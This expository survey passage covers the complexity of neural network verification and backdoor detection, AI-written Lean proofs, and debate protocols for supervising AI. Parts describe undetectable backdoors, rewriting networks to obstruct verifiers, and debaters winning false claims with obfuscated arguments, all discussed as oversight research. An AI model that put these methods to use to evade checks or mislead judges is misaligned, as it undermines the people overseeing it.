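Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether d could be removed from the exponent. They studied positivity, which asks whether any input makes the output positive. A verifier that can prove "the output is never positive" also answers this question. They proved that for every fixed ℓ of at least 2, positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard with d as the parameter. Even for one hidden layer, an FPT algorithm for positivity would therefore give an FPT algorithm for Clique.

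The proof for one hidden layer starts from Multicolored Clique, here again the search for ten mutually corroborating sources from ten countries. The reduction builds a network with one input per country:

1. Give every source a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of sources have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property. Setting a country's input to a source's number selects that source.
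2. For each source, use three neurons to make a spike. It reaches 1 when the country's input equals the source's number and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/8.
3. For each corroborating pair from different countries, use three neurons to make a ridge. It reaches 1 when the two countries' inputs add up to the pair's sum and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/4.
4. Add up all the spikes and ridges, and subtract 54.

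The spikes for one country never overlap, so each country contributes at most 1, and so does each of the 45 pairs of countries. If the ten sources exist, selecting them gives 55 − 54 = 1. Conversely, the output is positive only if all 55 contributions are positive. Each input must then be close to the number of one source, and each pair of inputs must have a sum close to the sum for a corroborating pair. Because all the sums are different, that pair can only be the two selected sources, so the ten sources form a clique.

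The number of inputs stays at ten however many sources there are, as a parameterized reduction requires. The full theorem also allows removing the biases, which takes one more input. The weights are of moderate size and each hidden neuron has only a few, so requiring small or sparse weights would not make the problem easier.

The proof is simpler for deeper networks because the extra layers can evaluate logical formulas directly. Each additional layer handles one more alternation between "and" and "or", just as each higher level of the W-hierarchy allows one more.

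If depth is unlimited, the problem is hard even with a single input. One number can encode ten choices among 5,000 sources as its ten digits in base 5,000. The network recovers one digit per hidden layer and then tests the chosen sources. Positivity with d = 1 is therefore NP-hard. With the number of layers as the parameter, it is hard for every numbered level of the W-hierarchy.

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all the cells was essentially optimal, but they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted the following month. The W-hardness results still hold, so the exponent must grow with d unless FPT = W[1], but it might grow only like √d. Assuming the k × k Clique Hypothesis instead recovers the old bound for a single hidden layer, because the reduction turns a search for k sources into a network with about k inputs. Neither assumption rules out an algorithm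 that takes n^(d/2) steps, and Froese and colleagues list improvements of this kind as an open question.

### Easier questions about a network

Some questions about a network are FPT in its input dimension d. One is whether a network with one hidden layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. An algorithm can decide this in time (d+1)^d multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size. The first factor is 7,776 for d = 5 and about 26 billion for d = 10. With two hidden layers, the problem becomes as hard as Clique.

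The same is true of deciding whether a network outputs zero everywhere, or whether the function it computes is convex. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but with two hidden layers each is hard for W[1] or for coW[1], the class of problems whose complements are in W[1].

Restricting the network can also make a question easier. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative. A computer can then find the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, in either polynomial time or 2^d times a polynomial number of steps, depending on how one measures the change. Without the restriction, the problem is W[1]-hard even for one hidden layer. A developer can choose such an architecture in advance, but it can represent only convex functions.

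### What verifiers achieve

Practical verifiers handle networks for which algorithms with these running times would be far too slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which the α,β-CROWN verifier came first among 13 tools. One of the smaller benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks have five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers, so the bound on the number of cells is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹. The tools had 116 seconds to check each property. One of the larger benchmarks, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs.

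One benchmark includes results for the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. For each classifier, there were 10,000 questions of the form "can any change of at most this size to this image alter the classifier's answer?" With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN settled 57,006 of the 60,000.

The images in this test had at least 3,072 input values. An algorithm taking 2^d steps would be FPT in the input dimension d, but at d = 3,072 the number of steps would have 925 digits. A small input dimension therefore cannot explain the verifier's success. Depth and the size of the weights cannot explain it either, because the hardness results hold for a single hidden layer with weights of moderate size.

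The verifier first computes bounds on each neuron's value within the region. In the small network above, b is at most 3 and c is at most 1, so the output is at most 4. That is not enough to prove a limit of 3.5. The verifier then considers separately the cases where c is on and where c is off, because c is the only neuron that can switch inside the square. The output is at most 3 in both cases, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN does the same with much tighter bounds and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

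A neuron is stable if it cannot switch within the region. If u neurons are unstable, splitting all of them produces at most 2^u linear programs, so verification is FPT with u as the parameter. But u depends on both the network and the region, so the same network may have few unstable neurons for tiny changes to one image and thousands for larger changes to another.

The number of unstable neurons, u, only partly explains how long verification takes. With 100 unstable neurons there can be about 10³⁰ cases, but a verifier with good bounds may need only a few splits. The number of splits needed would be the ideal parameter, but it is known only after the verifier has finished.

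Whoever produces the network can greatly influence both numbers. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter, another source of benchmarks in the contest, rewrites a network to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function it computes. It is meant to create harder tests for verifiers, but a producer could use the same trick to obstruct a check. A checker can respond by rejecting any network that the verifier cannot certify in time.

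Training can make networks easier to verify, but apparently also less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, 1.3% of questions about the two networks trained to withstand larger changes remained unsettled, but these networks classified only 57% to 58% of unaltered images correctly. For the two trained to withstand smaller changes, 6.6% and 14.3% of questions remained unsettled, and the networks classified 84% and 85% of unaltered images correctly. The size of the changes in the questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

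Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a result by Soltanalian about networks whose weights and biases have all been changed slightly at random. No verifier that is always correct and always reaches an answer can run in expected polynomial time on these networks, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for all of NP. So if trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case, it must be because training does something more specific than adding randomness to the weights.

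A verifier's claim that a property holds is also harder to check than a claim that it fails, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the offending input. When two tools disagree, the contest therefore requires the one reporting a violation to prove it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Because verifiers have bugs, some benchmarks include problems whose answers the organisers already know.

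The contest does not yet test anything close to a large language model. Its vision transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties to be verified must also be exact conditions on numbers, such as a label not changing, which excludes properties such as an answer being honest.

### Backdoors and faulty weights

The properties so far concern every input in some region. Wurm considers eight security properties, some of which combine "there is" with "for every". For example, a network has a backdoor if *there is* a trigger pattern, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph, that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer *for every* input to which the pattern is added.

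Wurm proved that detecting such a trigger is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, if the trigger's values come from a finite set. Certifying robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't alter the answer, is coNP-complete, one level lower. Even when given a trigger, a checker still has to verify that it works on every input. To show that no trigger exists, the checker has to find, for each possible trigger, an input on which it fails. Unless the hierarchy collapses, trigger detection can't be reduced to polynomially many robustness checks.

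A short trigger makes the search easier. If the trigger is nine pixels in a known position, each black or white, a verifier can test all 512 possibilities one at a time. With t pixels there are 2^t tests, so t is a reasonable parameter when the verifier can handle each test. But the attacker chooses t and may choose a large one. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

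Some security properties are no harder to check than ordinary verification. Wurm shows that three are coNP-complete: that a private part of the input does not affect the output, that raising a certain input never lowers the output, and that changing someone's protected characteristics does not change the decision.

Verification becomes harder if the weights are uncertain, for instance because a fault has altered the memory that stores them. The problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for networks whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed. This is because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown signal, and linear programming cannot handle products of unknowns.

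### Explaining one decision

Suppose a bank's model uses 100 yes-or-no features to refuse someone a loan. The applicant could ask for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the refusal, whatever the values of the others. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values could be changed to reverse the decision. People want short explanations, so the number of features in the explanation, k, is a natural parameter.

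A short contrastive explanation is easy to check by running the model on the altered application. Finding one with at most five features means trying up to 79 million combinations, the familiar n^k search. An abductive explanation of five features must hold for all 2⁹⁵ ways of filling in the other 95, so checking it is a verification problem, even though a person can read the five features quickly.

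*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging how interpretable a type of model is by how hard such questions are to answer. By this standard, decision trees and linear classifiers are easier to interpret than neural networks. The paper also related the depth of a restricted kind of network to a hierarchy of parameterized complexity classes, which suggests that deeper networks are harder to explain.

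*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applies parameterized complexity to models that people usually regard as transparent. One such model is a decision tree, which asks about one feature at a time until it reaches a decision. To check an abductive explanation, a computer follows every branch consistent with it and sees whether they all end in a refusal. It can then find an explanation with no unnecessary features by starting with all 100 and dropping each one that isn't needed. This explanation may not be the shortest, though. Finding the shortest abductive explanation is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter, while finding the shortest contrastive one takes polynomial time.

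A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, and explaining its decisions is much harder. Limiting the length k of an abductive explanation doesn't help, because the problem is hard even when k = 0. The empty set is an abductive explanation exactly when the forest refuses everybody, and deciding whether it does is coNP-hard even if each tree has constant size.

The problem becomes FPT if both the number of trees and the size of each tree are parameters. The proof translates the forest into a circuit and applies a theorem related to Courcelle's, using a logic that can express vote counts. The circuit's width is at most 3 · 2^s, where s is the total number of leaves for the rarer decision in each tree. For ten trees with ten such leaves each, this bound is about 4 × 10³⁰, so the theorem doesn't help with the forests people use in practice.

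### Finding the responsible neurons

An explanation in terms of features does not show how the network arrived at its answer. To find out how, researchers look for circuits, small groups of neurons that account for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this search in multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form part of language models.

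The table gives some of their results for behaviour on given inputs. The parameters in the W-hardness results include the network's depth, number of outputs, largest weight and bias, and the number k of neurons.

| Question | Classical complexity | Parameterized complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can some k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Does removing some k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
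| Can k neurons force a chosen output if they receive their activity from another input? | NP-complete | W[2]-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coW[1]-hard, but FPT in the size of H |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples and not to another? | polynomial time | |

Even with all these quantities fixed, the problems remain hard because the hidden layers can still be wide. If width and depth were both parameters, the whole network would be small, and a computer could try every subset of neurons. The result for H uses this kind of search. If H has 20 neurons, there are about a million subsets, and testing each one takes a single run of the network.

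A single run is enough to check whether a proposed circuit reproduces a network's output on one input, but the circuit may behave differently from the network on other inputs. Deciding whether some small circuit agrees with the network on *every* input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as is detecting a backdoor. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks faithful on test data but is not faithful elsewhere.

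They also propose an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. The circuit may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. A minimal circuit has none, though it need not be the smallest circuit possible. If removing all the neurons changes the output, then removing them one by one must reach a step where the output changes, and the neurons left just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. A binary search finds such a step among 5,000 neurons in about 13 runs.

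A widely used method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Because the method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general.

Verifiers can support stronger claims about a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes searches that certify that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs, not just at tested points. The quasi-minimal search was the fastest of its methods, but it produced larger circuits for people to interpret.

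## Machine-checked proofs: a long proof and a short statement

A neural-network verifier is a large program, and anyone who relies on its answers has to trust all of it. A proof assistant such as Lean requires much less trust. People, search programs and language models can help write a proof, but a small program called the kernel then checks every step. (This is unrelated to a Vertex Cover kernel, which is a compressed version of a problem.) A person only has to judge whether the theorem's statement, and the definitions behind it, express the intended claim.

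### How the work divides

Suppose a library contains the lemma "for every n, if n is even, then n² is even" and a proof that 12 is even. A proof that 12² is even cites the lemma, gives 12 as the value of n, and cites the proof that 12 is even. The kernel substitutes 12 for n in the lemma, checks that the second citation proves that 12 is even, and checks that the lemma's conclusion matches the claim. The kernel doesn't have to search for a proof, and that search is the W[1]-hard part.

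Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The machine's work grows with the length of the proof, while the person's work depends on the statement. These correspond to the two terms of the additive FPT bound.

### What a person has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n > 2. To judge the Lean version of this statement, a reader needs to know how Lean defines whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof uses far more advanced notions, such as modular forms, but they don't appear in the statement. A mistake in defining them might make the proof fail, but it couldn't make the kernel accept a false statement about whole numbers.

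A statement takes longer to judge when its definitions depend on layers of other definitions. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Their classification theorem states that each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 "sporadic" groups. Scientific American called the theorem "quite simple" compared with its proof, and *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states it in Lean in only a few lines. But those lines refer to definitions of all the families and sporadic groups, and each of these rests on further definitions.

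Some mistakes in these definitions are more dangerous than others. If the definition of one family admitted every finite group, the classification would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a short proof of it. If someone garbled the definition of a sporadic group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. An auditor should therefore look mainly for conclusions that are too broad and hypotheses that are too narrow.

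Reading a definition isn't always enough to tell whether it is correct. Van Doorn defined several sporadic groups by listing generators and equations between them, and few people could spot a wrong equation in such a list. A contributor to the Lean community chat archive (2024) thought that defining these groups would be easy but that proving anything about them would be much harder. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, has since constructed eight of the families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proved how many elements each group has and that it is simple. With such a proof, a reader can check the definition by comparing one number with the published value instead of studying a page of equations.

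### Three very long proofs

The table gives figures from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's software proofs.

| Claim | Lines of proof | What a person has to judge | Errors found |
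|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | one line about whole numbers | false lemmas that AI agents had proposed |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | a short statement and the definitions of 18 families and 26 groups | 34 notable problems in the published proof, and many small ones |
| 123 software libraries have no memory errors | 180 million | specifications made from existing tests, and a model of the processor | hundreds of bugs |

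Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Fermat proof in eleven days in August 2026. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A person reading the proof at five seconds a line, 40 hours a week, would need nearly nine years to finish. A computer with 96 processor cores builds and checks it in just under six hours.

Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Two months after he presented it in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. The Lean proof has about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's, largely because he relied on earlier results that the agents also had to prove.

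Axiom's staff and their AI agents formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, so the 34 notable problems amount to about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Human referees had missed the error, even though one of the best-known theorems in algebra depended on that proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by another route.

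Sometimes the statements are long too. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the length of the Lean version as 16 million lines. The library has no single final theorem, so vouching for all of it would mean judging thousands of statements. Someone who uses one result only has to judge that result and its definitions.

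### Proofs about software

For the software libraries, Anthropic started from fuzzing tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. A program converted each test into a formal specification, and Claude proved in Rocq, another proof assistant, that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs of the full size, so testing could never cover them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that some of the bugs had escaped detection for years.

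Because the conversion is automatic, a person can check the conversion method instead of reading a separate specification for every library. The company Theorem Labs applied the same idea in *lf-lean*, a project that translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. The project defines once what makes a translation correct, and a program applies this definition to every statement. The company reports that this took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The approach works when the same definition of correctness applies to many tasks, as it does for translations.

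The library proofs don't cover errors caused by several threads running at once, by dynamic linking (loading other code when the program starts) or by faulty hardware. They also can't cover functions that the original tests never call. A library without memory errors may still give wrong answers, so Claude also proved that one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, follows the published standard.

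### Auditing a statement

The statement of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more complicated than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. It has to define how to write a formula as input, what kind of machine runs the algorithm and how to count the machine's steps. A mistake in any of these definitions could make the theorem trivial. For example, if each step could do an unlimited amount of work, even exhaustive search would count as fast.

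Szeider examined the Lean statement but did not judge the proof. He found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the exponent has an extra factor of log log n but is still small enough to refute the hypothesis. The Lean proof therefore can't be cited for the paper's sharper bound, as readers can see from the statement.

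OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, led to a dispute of this kind. The theorem is that the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and the Lean proof has about 230,000 lines. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports disagreement about whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which the kernel can't check.

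It helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement. For the Fermat proof, a program called comparator confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in a reference file, which relies only on Mathlib, Lean's main community library. A reader can look at that file and ignore the 13 million lines. An independent statement is harder to get for new results, because the system that finds the theorem often also writes its formal statement, and may write one that is easier to prove.

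The same caution applies to anyone using an intermediate result. The Fermat proof contains theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and Wiles, but they cover only the special cases that the proof needs. Its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

### Length, depth and the number of lemmas

A long proof can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each lemma to the lemmas it relies on. The proof's depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows. To check a lemma's proof, the kernel uses only the *statements* of the lemmas cited there, so a deep proof takes no more work to check than a shallow one with the same individual steps. Prove2Me, the platform the Claude agents used, checks each theorem separately in this way. These checks alone would allow two theorems to rely on each other. Anthropic's team ruled this out two days after the agents finished by building the whole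 proof as a single Lean project.

Both proofs consist of short pieces. The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 helper lemmas, averaging 23 lines each. The classification has 2.05 million declarations (theorems, lemmas and definitions), averaging 21 lines each. It is more than three times as long as the Fermat proof because it has more pieces.

Lemmas shorten proofs because a result proved once can be used many times. Suppose the first of 30 lemmas uses a basic fact twice, and each later lemma uses the one before it twice. Written out without lemmas, the proof would contain about a billion copies of that fact. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in 1979 that removing all the lemmas from a proof in first-order logic can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials.

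Extra lemmas can also reduce depth. Suppose A₀ implies A₁, A₁ implies A₂, and so on up to A₁₀₂₄. Following the chain takes 1,024 levels. If we instead join neighbouring implications in pairs, then join the results in pairs, and so on, we reach "A₀ implies A₁₀₂₄" after ten levels, using 1,023 extra lemmas. But if a late step relies on hundreds of earlier results, the joined lemmas must mention all of them. Their statements then become long, which hardly affects the kernel but makes them much harder for a person to judge.

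The Claude agents' proof is longer than necessary because they proved each theorem in isolation. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and over 300 files contain the same basic lemma. This repetition makes the kernel's check somewhat slower but no less reliable. Maintenance is a bigger problem, since moving the proof to a newer version of Lean required repairing 5,672 files individually.

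### When one step is expensive

The number of lines in a proof is only a rough guide to the kernel's work. Lean treats two expressions as equal if computing them gives the same result, so checking a one-line proof can require a long computation.

A proof that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime could have the kernel try every possible divisor up to the square root, which would take about 1.5 billion divisions. A longer proof could include a certificate listing the twelve different primes that divide 2⁶¹ − 2, which the kernel would use in a standard test based on powers of a suitable number. The kernel would then need fewer than 2,000 multiplications, plus some easy checks on the twelve primes.

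Lean normally limits the computation for each declaration. About 11,700 files in the Fermat proof override this limit, some raising it to 2,000 times the default and others removing it. A checker who receives proofs from an untrusted prover should therefore limit computing time as well as proof length, and ask for a certificate when a step exceeds the limit.

### What a valid proof can leave out

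Lean allows users to add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Van Doorn's 2019 project used an axiom that proves *any* statement to state theorems without including their proofs. He did this openly and it was harmless, but the same axiom somewhere in 43 million lines would make a proof worthless. Readers don't have to search for it, because Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. The Fermat proof depends only on the three axioms that Mathlib uses. The kernel could also contain a bug, so the team checked the proof with nanoda, a second kernel written independently in another programming language.

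For software, the proof is about a mathematical model of the program. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic code into Lean and have AI systems write the proofs. Lean's kernel catches any mistake in the proofs, but a mistake in the translation could leave a correct proof about the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the model and the specification. The software that runs a verified program can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

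Many claims have no formal statement. Nobody can yet write in Lean that a medical trial is well designed or that a summary is fair, so the kernel has nothing to check. Even in mathematics, a formal proof may not provide the understanding people want. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, considers Claude's proof an extraordinary achievement, but in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Liu notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. A reader can be sure that the hypothesis is true after judging a short statement, but learning why may take much longer.

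### AI referees for informal proofs

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about half of them unverified. According to Liu, OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

Liu helped develop OSVerify, an AI referee in which one agent proposes errors and another checks whether they are real. A specific alleged error usually concerns a few lines, so it is much easier to check than the claim that a whole paper is correct. In one number-theory paper, OSVerify found an error that three leading AI systems had missed in twelve rounds of review. It also found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.

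The Fermat project provides some evidence from a formal proof. Before agents tried to prove a lemma, other agents usually reviewed its statement informally. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma after reasoning loosely about a case, and a second agent found a counterexample by computing that case. If both had missed the error, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would never have accepted a proof, a safeguard that informal papers lack.

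Liu's examples are selected successes, so they don't show how many errors OSVerify misses or how often it reports an error that isn't there. Measuring either would require papers whose errors are already known. Axiom's list of errors in the classification literature could serve as a test, provided the AI referee had not seen the list in training.

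## Debate between AI systems: checking cost set by depth and sensitivity

OSVerify has one AI agent check another's objections to a proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a similar contest as a general way to supervise AI systems, including on questions that have no formal statement. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said "the most useful true thing". Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

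Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and replies, but a debate follows a single branch, so here the judge has not compared beaches or prices. That branch is good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters choose their best replies. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

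### Why a polynomial-time judge reaches PSPACE

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. If one debater supplies a string and the program checks it, the system can answer questions in NP. If a second debater may reply, the system can answer questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, where the first debater needs a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

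For example, a computation with 1,000 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰¹ steps before it repeats itself, far too many to replay. Alice states the result and what the memory contained halfway through. If her result is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and they keep halving the disputed part. After about 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate with such a judge can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could explore every possible debate one branch at a time, using only polynomial memory.

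We can learn little from this theorem about how much work a person would have to do. Even in the example, the debaters produce about a million bits of memory contents. A judge who needs n³ steps also counts as polynomial-time, but for n = 10,000, a person doing one step a second would need over 30,000 years.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. This measure is closer to the judge's effort. They also give two protocols for questions that a known circuit can answer.

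One protocol follows a path through the circuit. Suppose the circuit has two-input AND and OR gates (any NOT gates can move down to the circuit's inputs). Alice claims the output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1.

1. The debate starts at the output gate.
2. At an AND gate, Alice points to an input that she says is 0.
3. At an OR gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 1.
4. They move to the gate that produced that input and continue until they reach a bit of the original question.
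5. The judge reads the choices to see where the path ends, then reads that bit. Alice wins if it is 0.

If the output really is 0, Alice can keep the path on gates with value 0, because an AND gate with value 0 has at least one input that is 0 and an OR gate with value 0 has two. If the output is 1, Bob can similarly keep the path on gates with value 1. The judge reads at most one bit per level of the circuit and one bit of the question, so the total is at most the circuit's depth plus 1.

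The other protocol suits circuits that are deep but not very large:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output, contradicting her own claim, he names the output gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a million gates that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more.

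In a PSPACE debate, the judge's own calculation is a circuit of polynomial size, so Alice can write that out too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Any question that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge can therefore be settled by a judge who reads only on the order of log n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that the judge must read at least log n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, so a judge who read fewer than log n bits could never look at some of the question's bits. Choosing positions at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

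The theorems assume all-powerful debaters. For a circuit of a million gates this hardly matters, since evaluating it takes a computer a fraction of a second. For a PSPACE problem the debaters may need exponential time. The 23 bits also have exact meanings, because anyone can look up what an AND gate should do. Whether a report treats its evidence fairly is a different kind of question, and a protocol can only put it to a person and take the answer. Such a call, to a human judgement or another source whose inner workings the protocol does not use, is an oracle query. (The oracle here need not be all-powerful, unlike the one that receives a kernel from a clerk.)

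### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

If the debaters have limited computing power, Alice can win with a false claim. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is composite, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. But to say which range is wrong he has to find a factor, which much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to do. If he guesses, he is probably wrong, and if he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ranges.

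Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose unprompted in experiments. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol, avoids it by making Alice write out the whole argument down to the points a person can judge. Bob can then check every point, but the debate loses the advantage of following a single branch.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed another remedy, prover–estimator debate, in 2025. Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He gives a probability for each, and Alice picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judgement settles it after the last round. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named the right direction.

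In the example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. Alice can't tell which one it is either, so she will probably pick a range without a factor, where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If x is prime, Alice can't win by dividing the possible factors into ranges, because that argument fails if even one sub-claim is wrong, and Bob only has to express a little doubt about each one. She needs an argument that holds even if a few sub-claims are wrong, such as one based on the Miller–Rabin test. This test checks x against a number called a base, and a composite x fails for at least three quarters of the possible bases. So if x passes for nearly every base, it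 is prime, even if a few of the reported results are wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call such arguments stable in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026). The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error. Under the corrected theorem, Bob can win on average against false claims with only moderately more computing power than Alice. His extra work grows roughly like 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For q = 10 that is already a factor of about a billion, so q has to stay very small.

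### Splitting a claim that can survive mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too easily overturned or picks one sub-claim at random to pursue, and he doesn't have to estimate anything.

In their example, an AI system has done some social science research and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everybody agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that two thirds of them, 66, qualify. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice has misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob can't read all the papers, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a misreported one is at least 17/66, or slightly over a quarter.

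If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, one misreported paper would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object instead that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

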